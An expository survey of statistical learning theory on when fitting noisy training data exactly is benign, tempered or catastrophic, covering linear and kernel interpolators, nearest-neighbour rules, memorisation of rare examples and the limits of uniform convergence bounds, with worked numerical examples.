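Suppose the labels are +1 with probability 0.9 whatever the input, one strong feature always equals 1, and the weak parts have equal length. The expression is then proportional to 0.9(1 − v)² + 0.1(1 + v)², which is smallest at v = 0.8. The classifier fits every −1 in the training data but predicts +1 for almost every new input, so its risk approaches the Bayes risk of 0.1.

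Shamir also considers classes that a linear boundary separates perfectly before noise flips some labels. For almost any distribution of the strong features, interpolation is benign up to some positive noise level. For certain symmetric distributions, it is benign at every noise level below one half. But for some distributions, the weighted loss is a poor substitute for the error rate, and interpolation is not benign. The weak directions are probably still essential, since *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) suggests that benign interpolation in classification also requires a tail with large effective rank.

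### Other norms and heavier tails

Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, but other optimisers can minimise other norms. The ℓp norm of a weight vector is the p-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|ᵖ. It is the Euclidean length for p = 2, the sum of absolute weights for p = 1 and the largest absolute weight for p = ∞. In some settings, the optimiser Adam finds the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

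Most earlier results for these norms relied on Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that interpolation can be benign for every p above 1 when the features are independent and sub-Gaussian. Suppose that the signal lies in K strong features and that M weak features each have variance s². Let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. If K is small compared with n, then, up to logarithmic factors, interpolation is benign when n is much larger than s²·M^(2/q)·K^max(2/p − 1, 0) and much smaller than M^min(2/q, 1).

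For the worked example with 1,000 examples, the limits are:

| Norm | n must be far above | n must be far below |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.1 | 0.003 | 12 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| p = 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| p = ∞ | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The example satisfies both conditions comfortably only for p = 2. For p = 1.1 there are far too few weak features, and for p = ∞ their variance is too large. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so the table does not prove that interpolation fails for the other norms.

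For p = 1, interpolation can fail completely. With suitable Gaussian inputs, the excess risk goes to zero, though only as fast as σ²/ln(M/n). Barzilai and Shamir instead use features that equal +s or −s with equal probability, and choose a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution. With more than 2n·2ⁿ features, the excess risk is at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it can grow with the sample size. With that many features, every pattern of signs across the n examples probably occurs in at least one feature. The norm of the weights needed to fit the errors left by the strong features then depends only on the largest error. Minimizing the norm therefore favors a small largest error over a small average squared error, and a few extreme labels can determine the strong weights.

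*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) allows heavier tails for norms with p between 1 and ∞. One theorem requires independent features with slightly more than 2q finite moments and noise with a finite fourth moment. For p = 2, the features need slightly more than four finite moments, which Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has. Another result allows some dependence between features. For p = 2, the paper's conditions, which include the signal in the weak directions going to zero, match the best possible ones.

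A norm that suits the signal is not always the best choice for interpolation. When only one feature matters, the ℓ1 norm helps identify it by favouring solutions with few nonzero weights, but it spreads the noise over too few of the other features. Adamczak and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaussian data with n² features, in which the excess risk was σ²/ln n for the ℓ1 norm and nearly σ²/n for an ℓp norm with p slightly above 1. For 1,000 examples, these are 0.14σ² and 0.001σ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

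### From linear models to neural networks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues note that very wide networks that behave almost like linear models with fixed features can have the slowly falling eigenvalues and large but finite number of features that benign interpolation requires. But the theorem does not apply to these networks, because the features are all functions of the same input and so their components are not independent. Tsigler and Bartlett's more general bounds do not need independence and cover many kernel methods, such as polynomial kernels with bounded inputs. These bounds still require either that the weak parts of the training inputs be nearly perpendicular and similar in length, or that an explicit penalty be large enough to compensate.

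Benign interpolation has also been proved for networks that are not close to linear models. Shamir cites a 2022 result by Frei and colleagues, who prove it for classification with two-layer networks when the data come from two well-separated distributions. The networks use a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, an activation function that gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Bartlett, Long and colleagues leave open whether a slowly decaying tail in a high but finite number of dimensions also explains benign interpolation in deep networks.

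## Where fitting noise raises the error, and where not fitting does

When interpolation is benign, a wrong label affects predictions almost only at its own training point. But with many common methods, predictions follow the wrong label throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. As the sample grows, these neighbourhoods shrink, but their number increases at the same rate.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

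With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the nearest-neighbour rule had a risk of 0.18, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.1. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, under some smoothness assumptions, its risk for large samples is at most twice the Bayes risk, as *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* recounts. For two classes, the argument has four steps:

1. Let η(x) be the probability of the label +1 at x, and suppose it varies continuously. As the sample grows, the nearest training input moves arbitrarily close to x, so its label is also +1 with probability close to η(x).
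2. A fresh label at x is independent of the neighbour's label. The two disagree with probability 2η(1 − η).
3. The Bayes predictor is wrong at x with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. So the probability of disagreement is also 2r(1 − r).
4. The average of r over all inputs is R⋆, and the average of r² is at least R⋆². The limiting risk is therefore at most 2R⋆ − 2R⋆² = 2R⋆(1 − R⋆), which is at most 2R⋆.

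If r is 0.1 everywhere, the limit is exactly 0.18. The limit can also be lower than the bound. The excess risk at x is r(1 − 2r), which is zero where the labels are certain or are coin flips, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at r = 1/4. If half of the inputs have certain labels and the other half have coin-flip labels, both the Bayes risk and the limiting risk are 0.25.

For real-valued labels with noise variance σ², copying one label gives an excess risk of σ². Joining neighbouring points on a line with straight segments does slightly better. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the prediction's noise has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3. *Fit without fear* (2021) describes simplicial interpolation, which extends this to triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For a new input uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional cell of this kind, the noise contributes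 2σ²/(d + 2), or σ²/6 for d = 10. More data makes the cells smaller, but each prediction still averages only d + 1 labels, so this error remains.

### Averages with infinite weights

An interpolator can average a growing number of labels if its weights become infinite at the training points. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, analysed the local average described earlier, with weights u⁻ᵃ within a bandwidth h. Their proof that it reaches the best possible rate of convergence bounds two errors:

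- The variance is at most of order σ²/(nhᵈ), because about nhᵈ examples lie within the bandwidth. The proof needs the average squared weight to be finite, which requires a to be below d/2.
- The squared bias is at most of order h^(2β) if the true function changes by at most a constant times uᵝ over a distance u, with β at most 1. Every label in the average comes from within a distance h, so this holds however unequal the weights are.

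Choosing h = n^(−1/(2β + d)) makes both errors of order n^(−2β/(2β + d)). The theorem requires the density of the inputs to stay between two positive constants. A second version covers smoother functions, with β up to 2.

For β = 1, d = 1 and 1,000 examples, the bandwidth is 0.1 and the error is of order 0.01. In ten dimensions, the error is of order 0.32 for 1,000 examples and 0.1 for a million. No other method can guarantee a better rate for such functions, so interpolation does not cause the slow decrease in error in high dimensions.

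*Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) proves the same rate for a weighted average of the k nearest neighbours, where k grows with the sample size. For β = 1 and d = 1, k is on the order of 100 for 1,000 examples.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that the training error does not help choose the bandwidth h, because the local average fits the data exactly for every h.

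### Standard kernels in fixed dimension

When the dimension stays fixed as the sample grows, the minimum-norm interpolator for a standard kernel usually does worse than a purpose-built interpolator such as the local average. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved this for the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), in odd dimensions. They assumed a smooth true function that is not zero everywhere, inputs spread over a ball with bounded density, and noise of +1 or −1. With probability close to 1, the squared error then stays above a positive constant for every c, even one chosen after seeing the data.

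The proof covers two ranges of c:

- If c is at most of order n^(1/d), the kernel is wide compared with the gaps between training points. The interpolator is then too smooth to return to the true function quickly after passing through a wrong label. Around most points it stays wrong over a distance of order n^(−1/d), which is a volume of order 1/n. With n such regions, the total volume does not shrink.
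- If c is larger, the kernel is narrow, and the interpolator falls towards zero between training points. It then misses the true function itself. With 1,000 points spaced 0.001 apart on a line and c = 10,000, each kernel has fallen to 0.7 per cent of its peak halfway to the next point.

The two ranges overlap, so no value of c avoids both problems. The local average with infinite weights avoids the second problem because it divides by the total weight, so between its spikes it returns to the average of nearby labels instead of to zero. Rakhlin and Zhai believe their result also holds in even dimensions.

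In *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) cover many more kernels. Kernel regression is linear regression on the kernel's eigenfunctions, so the kernel's eigenvalues play the same role as the variances λᵢ in the previous section. Li and colleagues assume that the i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−β) for some β above 1, that the kernel is reasonably continuous, and that every label has some noise. They also assume a technical condition that holds if the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. Then, for every ε above 0, the squared error of kernel interpolation is at least of order σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough.

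Li and colleagues start their proof from kernel ridge regression with penalty λ, whose variance is about σ²λ^(−1/β)/n. For β = 2 and a million examples, this is 0.001σ² at λ = n⁻¹ and 0.25σ² at λ = n^(−1.8). They show that the formula remains accurate almost down to λ = n^(−β), where it would give σ². Lowering the penalty never reduces the variance, so the interpolator, with λ = 0, has at least as much variance as ridge regression with any positive penalty.

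The theorem would allow an error that shrinks like 1/ln n, so it does not quite prove that the error stays above a constant. But that rate is very slow, since 1/ln n is still 0.07 for a million examples. The result also covers the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of extremely wide networks, for inputs on a sphere. Such networks therefore predict poorly when trained to fit noisy labels exactly, and Li and colleagues conclude that benign interpolation in real networks needs a different explanation.

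In *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, Yang (2025) removed the continuity assumption and also measured the error in norms that penalise roughness. With β = 2, the squared error grows almost as fast as √n in a norm a quarter of the way from ordinary squared error to the kernel's own norm. The interpolator gets rougher with more data, even where its values are nearly right.

### Smoothness as the only guide

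Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that smoothness alone is enough to cause these failures, even without the special form of kernel methods. A function's Sobolev norm measures the size of the function and its derivatives up to order k, using averages of p-th powers. The theorem covers every interpolator whose norm is at most A times the smallest possible.

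For three-dimensional inputs with k = 2 and p = 2, the argument runs as follows:

1. One way to interpolate is to place a separate bump on each training point. The typical distance between neighbours is of order n^(−1/3), and the squared norm of all the bumps together is of order n^(4/3). The smallest possible squared norm is at most this large.
2. A fixed fraction of the training points have clearly wrong labels and no other point within a distance of order n^(−1/3).
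3. To get from a wrong label back to a good prediction within a distance r, a function needs a local squared norm of at least order 1/r. If r is a small fraction of n^(−1/3), the total norm is too small for this to happen at more than half of the noisy points.
4. Around each of the others, the predictions stay wrong over a volume of order 1/n. There are of order n such points, so the total volume stays above a constant.

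Ignoring constants, 1,000 points allow a total squared norm of 10,000, and each quick return costs at least 10.

The lower bound on the excess risk is proportional to A⁻⁶ in this case. Making the spikes ten times narrower multiplies the squared norm by ten, and so the norm by about 3.2, but divides their volume by 1,000. So if A can grow with the sample, the theorem no longer guarantees that the error stays above a constant. Mücke and Steinwart's good interpolator avoids a large error in a similar way, by using extremely small boxes around the training points.

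The theorem requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. The lower limit ensures that the functions are continuous. The upper limit keeps the variance of the penalty for a bump finite, since unusually close pairs of points need very steep bumps. For d = 3 and p = 2, only k = 2 qualifies. Li and colleagues cover smoother functions for p = 2, but their conclusion is slightly weaker. Karhadkar and colleagues also assume that the best predictor is itself smooth, that extreme labels are rare, and that the loss is zero only for an exactly correct value, which excludes the error rate of a classifier.

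All these results keep the dimension d fixed. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews results in which d grows with the sample size n, with n of order d^g for a fixed exponent g. Kernel interpolation can then converge to the true function, but it fails to when g is a whole number. For other exponents, it reaches the best possible rate only if the true function is not too smooth. It is often unclear whether a fixed or growing dimension better describes a given dataset, because the data may vary along far fewer dimensions than the number of recorded values.

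### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

An interpolator that is not benign can still predict well. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, divide learning methods by the limit of their expected risk as the sample grows:

| | Regression with squared loss | Classification with K balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes risk | Bayes risk |
| Tempered | Above the Bayes risk but finite | Between the Bayes risk and random guessing |
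| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing |

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered in the example with 10 per cent wrong labels. The categories also apply to methods that do not interpolate, so Mallinar and colleagues call a suitably regularised kernel method benign even though it does not fit the noise.

For kernel interpolation, the eigenvalues λᵢ determine the category. Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula in which the limiting risk is the limit of

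σ²·n/(n − ΣLᵢ²), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

Here Lᵢ is the fraction of the i-th component that the method learns, and κ is the number for which the fractions add up to n. If n components have Lᵢ = 1 and all others have Lᵢ = 0, then ΣLᵢ² = n and the risk is infinite. If instead 100n components have Lᵢ = 0.01, then ΣLᵢ² = 0.01n and the risk is only about 1.01σ². Slowly falling eigenvalues spread the fit over many components, much as a large effective rank does. The formula gives:

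| Eigenvalues | Example | Limiting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·(ln i)ᵅ), α > 1 | No well-known kernel in finite dimension | σ² (benign) |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | Laplace kernel and ReLU neural tangent kernel, with α = 1 + 1/d | ασ² (tempered) |
| i^(−ln i) or faster | Gaussian kernel | Infinite (catastrophic) |

For the Laplace kernel in ten dimensions, the excess risk is about 0.1σ², which may be acceptable in practice. In simulations with random Gaussian features and eigenvalues i^(−α), the risk came close to ασ².

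The formula treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, so its constant can be wrong for real kernels. In one dimension, it gives an excess risk of σ² for the Laplace kernel. But with many points on a line, the Laplace interpolator approaches the straight segments described earlier, whose excess risk is 2σ²/3. Mallinar and colleagues note that they could not tell from their simulations whether the excess for this kernel is exactly σ²/d or a smaller multiple. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) proves a much looser upper bound. For these eigenvalues, it allows the variance to grow like n^(2/d), up to logarithmic factors, so it does not show that the limit is finite.

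The infinite-sample limit can also be a poor guide to the error at realistic sample sizes. In theory, the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically, yet its error on 1,000-dimensional synthetic data showed no sign of diverging with up to a million examples.

Weighted averages can fall into all three categories. Suppose the weight is u⁻ᵃ at every distance u, with no bandwidth. Karhadkar and colleagues cite *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) for the result that the exponent alone can make such an interpolator benign, tempered or catastrophic. The number of examples at distance about u grows like u^(d−1), which explains why:

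- If a is above d, the few nearest examples carry most of the weight, and their noise remains in the prediction.
- If a is below d, distant examples carry most of the weight, and the prediction misses local changes in the true function.
- If a = d, every doubling of the distance adds about the same total weight. The share of any few examples then goes to zero, though only about as fast as 1/ln n. Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that this version is consistent, as Belkin and colleagues recount.

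### Networks trained on noisy labels

Mallinar and colleagues then flipped a fraction of the training labels, trained networks until they fit the noisy labels, and tested them on clean ones. In one experiment, a wide residual network learned to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Its test error increased with the fraction of flipped labels and leveled off above zero as the training set grew.

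For the classification tasks, the curves approached straight lines with a slope of about 1, so flipping another 10 per cent of the training labels added about 10 percentage points to the test error. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope for two classes, because it copies a training label, which is wrong with the same probability that a label is flipped. Why deep networks behave like this is still an open question.

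The same pattern appeared in an even simpler task, where the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was always +1. After fitting noisy labels, a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units still made errors when tested against clean labels, with up to 360,000 training examples. A majority vote over the whole training set would almost certainly have given the correct label.

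On images of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, networks stopped early, at the epoch with the best validation result, came close to zero test error as the sample grew, even when many labels were wrong, but networks trained to an exact fit did not. In a regression experiment with noise variance 1, the test error first fell almost to 1. It began to rise once the training error dropped below 1, then levelled off at a value that hardly depended on the sample size.

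These experiments used moderately sized datasets with artificial noise. They can suggest a trend in the risk but cannot prove its limit. Mallinar and colleagues also leave open whether networks interpolate benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

The known theorems on neural networks give mixed results. Karhadkar and colleagues summarise work on two-layer networks trained on a constant function with flipped labels. Interpolation was benign when the dimension was at least of order n²·ln n, which is about seven million for 1,000 examples, but tempered in one dimension. They also cite a result for minimum-norm ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, where interpolation was tempered for absolute error but catastrophic for squared error. This is probably because the fitted function overshoots enormously on a few short stretches, and squaring gives those large errors much more weight.

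Madhow and Wang's upper bound on the risk for randomly drawn networks with corrupted labels matches tempered behaviour over a wide range of sample sizes, but eventually grows like ln n. Because this is only an upper bound, the risk itself need not diverge.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports newer measurements for 120 combinations of learning method, sample size and noise level, with 256 to 4,096 examples and up to 40 per cent noise. Training error barely predicted excess risk (correlation 0.14). How strongly the predictions at new inputs depended on the particular training sample was a much better guide. This dependence approached zero for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It approached 0.595 bits, the uncertainty of the labels themselves, for the nearest-neighbour rule and a single fully grown tree.

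For a fully connected network, the dependence rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits as the sample size grew, and the excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075. Three sample sizes are too few to tell whether this growth eventually stops. But the random forest and the network responded to more data in opposite ways, which confirms that the learning method matters more than the exact fit.

### Rare subgroups

In every case so far, leaving some labels unfitted has been safer. But a learner often cannot tell a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual example. Feldman (2020) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that not fitting such examples can reduce accuracy when the data contain many rare subgroups.

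Suppose half of all inputs belong to a few large groups that are easy to learn. The other half belong to 1,000 small subgroups, each with probability 1/2,000. All members of a subgroup share one label, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and cannot be predicted from the other subgroups. In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 607 subgroups do not appear, 303 appear once and 90 appear more than once.

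Now compare two learners. Both predict correctly for the large groups and for subgroups with at least two examples, and both have to guess for subgroups they have never seen. One also fits the single examples, while the other treats them as possible noise and guesses:

| | Fits single examples | Ignores single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0.15 |
| Error from unseen subgroups | 0.15 | 0.15 |
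| Error from subgroups seen once | 0 | 0.08 |
| Risk | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Each single example that the cautious learner gets wrong adds 1/2,000 to its risk, because that is the probability that a new input comes from the same subgroup. Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. A learner's risk exceeds that of the best possible algorithm by at least the number of single examples it misfits, multiplied by the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once. The bound includes similar terms for subgroups that appear twice or more.

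The loss is large only if many subgroups have a frequency near 1/n. Suppose the rare half of the inputs came instead from 500,000 subgroups, each with probability one in a million. The sample would contain about 500 examples that were each the only one from their subgroup, but ignoring all of them would add only 0.00025 to the risk, because new inputs would almost never come from the same subgroups.

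With some label noise, the learner still does better by fitting all the single examples, including those with wrong labels. If 10 per cent of these examples are mislabelled, copying their labels gives an error rate of 10 per cent on the subgroups concerned, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

But the argument applies only to examples whose labels the learner could not have predicted from the rest of the data. In a large group, the learner can predict the correct label from the other members, so leaving a wrong label unfitted does not raise the error. Fitting a subgroup's single training example also helps only if the learner can recognise that a new input belongs to that subgroup. So the theorem supports fitting rare examples, but not every label in the sample.

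Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined the memorisation score of a training example as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15, the score is 0.8. The influence of a training example on a test example is the change in the probability that the network labels the test example correctly when the training example is included.

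Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70 per cent of the data, because retraining networks separately for every omitted example would take far too long. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so every network contributed to the estimates for all examples.

Feldman and Zhang found that many training examples in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had high memorisation scores, and that removing them lowered test accuracy. They also looked for pairs in which a memorised training example had a large influence on a test example. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar, and most of the affected test examples depended strongly on only one training example, as expected from the argument about rare subgroups.

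This evidence is indirect, because leaving an example out differs from training on it without fitting it exactly. Some of the pairs were also near-duplicate photographs, which may be more common in these datasets than in practice. Wrongly labelled examples also get high memorisation scores, so a high score alone does not show that an example is useful.

### Training error below the noise level

In the regression experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, the test error began to rise once the training error fell below the noise variance. In other settings, stopping at that point can be far too early, as Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) show in *Memorize to Generalize*. They study linear regression with a fixed ratio of features to examples, γ = p/n > 1, as the noise variance σ² becomes small. Any method with a training error above a certain multiple of σ⁴ is then suboptimal, and its additional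 error on new data grows at least in proportion to its training error. For small σ², this threshold is far below the noise variance.

Ridge regression shows why. In the earlier model with uncorrelated features and true weights of squared length r², the best penalty is σ²γ/r². For small σ², a short calculation gives its training error as about

σ⁴·γ/(r²(γ − 1)).

With γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 0.01, the large-sample formulas give:

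| Method | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 2.0100 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.00005 | 2.0099 |
| Ridge with a training error equal to the noise variance | 0.01 | 2.0249 |

The best training error is 200 times smaller than the noise variance. When the ridge penalty is large enough to leave a training error of 0.01, about 99 per cent of that error is signal that the model has failed to fit. In the experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, the true function was constant and the network learned it early, so the remaining training error was mostly noise.

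The gain from the closer fit is 0.015, which is larger than the noise variance but less than 1 per cent of the excess risk. Most of the excess risk is the bias from having fewer examples than features. The best ridge solution also does not quite interpolate, although the interpolator is almost as good.

The argument depends on low noise. In the earlier ridge regression table, where σ² = 1, the best penalty leaves a training error of 0.28 and gives a clearly lower excess risk than interpolation.

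## Whether uniform convergence can be repaired

The classical bounds cover every function in the class, including many that training would never return, so an obvious repair is to leave those functions out. The random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues rule out useful bounds that depend only on the architecture, the images and the sample size. But a bound that also depends on the fitted model, for example on the size of its weights, can take different values for true and random labels.

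### Norms and margins

Linear classifiers show how this works. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most r. Random signs mostly cancel when one adds up the inputs, so the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most Br/√n, however many weights there are. Suppose also that y⟨w, x⟩ is at least γ on every training example. Now replace the 0–1 loss by a loss that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as y⟨w, x⟩ rises from 0 to γ. This loss is never below the 0–1 loss, it is zero on the whole training sample, and it changes by at most 1/γ per unit. Apart from a small term for the confidence level, the error rate is therefore at most

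2Br/(γ√n).

For B = r = 1, γ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.09, even with a million weights. With random labels, the margin is usually much smaller, which makes the bound larger.

Bounds for deep networks replace B with a combination of norms of the layers. The spectral norm sₖ of layer k is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Let Δₖ be the distance between the layer's trained and initial weights. For a network of depth d and width h, a bound by Neyshabur and colleagues is of order

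(r·d·√h/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂⋯s_d · √((Δ₁/s₁)² + … + (Δ_d/s_d)²),

up to logarithmic factors. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a similar bound with a different measure of distance.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter computed both bounds for networks with five layers of width 1,024. They trained the networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the correct class outscored every other class by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images. As the sample size n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples reduces the test error to about 30 per cent of its previous value and makes the bounds at least about 6.6 times as large.

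The norms cause this growth. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If the spectral norms of all five layers grew at the same rate, each grew as n^0.2, so the ratios Δₖ/sₖ also grew as n^0.2. Multiplying the product by these ratios and dividing by √n gives n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7, close to the measured rate. A bound based on counting parameters, of order dh/√n, at least shrinks as the sample grows.

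Requiring a larger margin γ did not remove the problem. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that training explores did not remove it either, because the distance between networks trained on two independent samples also grew with n. But the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth depends partly on how the network is trained.

### Flipping the noise

Perhaps some other property of the weights would give a better bound. To test this, Nagarajan and Kolter restricted the hypothesis class as far as possible, to the models that the algorithm returns. They set aside some unusual samples with total probability at most δ and considered the models trained on each of the remaining samples. The tightest possible uniform bound is the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over all these models and all these samples, including pairs in which the model is trained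 on one sample and its empirical risk is measured on another.

In their linear construction, both values of the label y are equally likely. Each input has a few signal features that form the vector 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other M features are independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/M each, so their squared length is about 32. The algorithm starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example to increase y⟨w, x⟩. The final weights are 2nu on the signal features and the sum of all yᵢ·(noise part of xᵢ) on the noise features.

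For 1,000 examples and a million noise features, y⟨w, x⟩ is approximately:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise features multiplied by −1 | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | −28 |

The classifier gets all the training examples right and misclassifies only about 0.004 per cent of new ones. But it misclassifies every example in the flipped sample, which is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. If δ is at most 1/4, excluding samples with total probability δ cannot break up all such pairs. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, with enough noise features, the true generalisation gap is at most ε while the tightest two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

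The margin bound for linear classifiers fails here too. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.66, and the training margin is about 36, so the bound is about 2 × 6 × 5.66/36 = 1.9, whatever the sample size. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a good classifier with few parameters and a small bound. But in this example, no two-sided argument can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

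A second experiment has no separate noise features. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and lie on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, one for each class. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training input to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting sample has the same distribution as the training sample, but the network misclassified all of it. The decision boundary extended past the other sphere near each training point, although it ran correctly between the two spheres at typical new inputs.

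They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations around the training points. These two features resemble the smooth and spiky parts of the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. Their results do not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Which side of the gap matters

In all these examples, a model with low risk does badly on a sample it was not trained on. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, reply that a gap in this direction is harmless, because a guarantee of good predictions only has to show that poor models are unlikely to fit the training data well. This requires an upper bound on risk minus empirical risk, not on the absolute difference.

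Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation. They add that existing techniques bound the gap between risk and empirical risk in both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. But their method cannot rule out one-sided bounds in general. If every typical sample leads to a model with risk at most ε, then risk minus empirical risk is at most ε for each of these models on every typical sample, because empirical risk is never negative.

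Bartlett and Long then prove a different negative result, which also covers one-sided bounds. They consider bounds on the excess risk of minimum-norm linear regression that depend only on the fitted model, the sample size n and the confidence level. The bounds must hold for all distributions of a fixed scale whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a given model, a bound also must not increase by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size. For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but the bound stays above a positive constant with probability at least one half. At high confidence levels, this happens for most sample sizes.

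The proof compares two situations that produce the same fitted models. Here is a simplified version:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution and treat them as the only possible inputs. A sample of 1,000 examples then contains about 632 different inputs, of which about 368 appear exactly once. At those 368, the model copies a noisy label, which gives an excess error of σ². Since they make up 37 per cent of all possible inputs, the excess risk is at least 0.37σ². Where an input appears several times with different labels, the minimum-norm solution predicts their average.
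2. Draw 632 inputs directly from the Gaussian distribution. Give each one the average of one or more noisy labels, with the same probabilities of one, two or more labels as in the first situation. No input ever repeats, and interpolation is benign.

When the sample sizes are suitably random, the fitted model has the same distribution in both situations. A valid bound must be at least 0.37σ² in the first situation, and the condition on sample size prevents it from being much smaller in the second.

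The training error, however, is about 0.37σ² in the first situation, because the model cannot fit conflicting labels for the same input, and zero in the second. A bound that uses the training error can distinguish the two. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, identify this as the crucial reason the theorem does not rule out their approach.

### Only the models that fit exactly

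Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) proposed that approach in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. They study Gaussian linear regression with a fixed number of strong features and a very large number of weak ones that are unrelated to the label. The weak features' total variance, T, is small compared with n. As in the earlier worked example, where n was 1,000 and T was 10, the weak features act like a ridge penalty and interpolation is benign.

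An interpolator's gap is at least the noise variance σ², so a bound can prove benign interpolation only if it approaches exactly σ². The results for three versions of uniform convergence are:

| Models that the bound covers | Limit of the largest gap |
|---|---|
| All models no longer than the minimum-norm interpolator | Infinite |
| Only the interpolators that the algorithm returns on typical samples, with a two-sided bound | At least 3σ² |
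| Interpolators at most α times as long as the minimum-norm interpolator | α²σ² |

The first bound fails because fitting noise requires long weight vectors. The squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator grows like σ²n/T, which is 100σ² in the worked example. A ball large enough to include this interpolator also contains models whose predictions are large in directions where the sample differs from the true distribution. For these models, the gap between training error and true error is of order σ²√(n/T), which grows with the sample size.

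The second result uses the flipping argument. Suppose there are no strong features and the labels are pure noise. A model that interpolates the flipped sample predicts −yᵢ at the original input xᵢ, so its average squared error on the original sample is about 4σ². Its risk is close to σ², which leaves a gap of about 3σ². The result still holds with strong features for many interpolation methods, including those that minimise the sum of absolute weights.

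The third version includes only models that fit the sample exactly, so the set of models depends on the sample. The bound for finite classes in the earlier section on classical bounds also covered only functions with no training errors. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro trace this form of uniform convergence back to the first theory of learning without noise. One-sided and two-sided bounds are equivalent here, since every model in the set has zero training error.

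The limit α²σ² has a simple explanation. Two interpolators differ by a vector v whose predictions are zero at every training input. Let κ be the largest variance that the predictions of such a vector can have at new inputs if v has length 1. The worst interpolator of length at most B then has a risk of about

R(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²),

where ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator. To change the weight on a strong feature by 1 without affecting the fit, one must cancel its effect at all n training inputs with weak features. This takes weak weights of squared length about n/T, so κ is about T/n. With B = α‖ŵ‖ and ‖ŵ‖² ≈ σ²n/T, the second term is (α² − 1)σ², and the total is α²σ².

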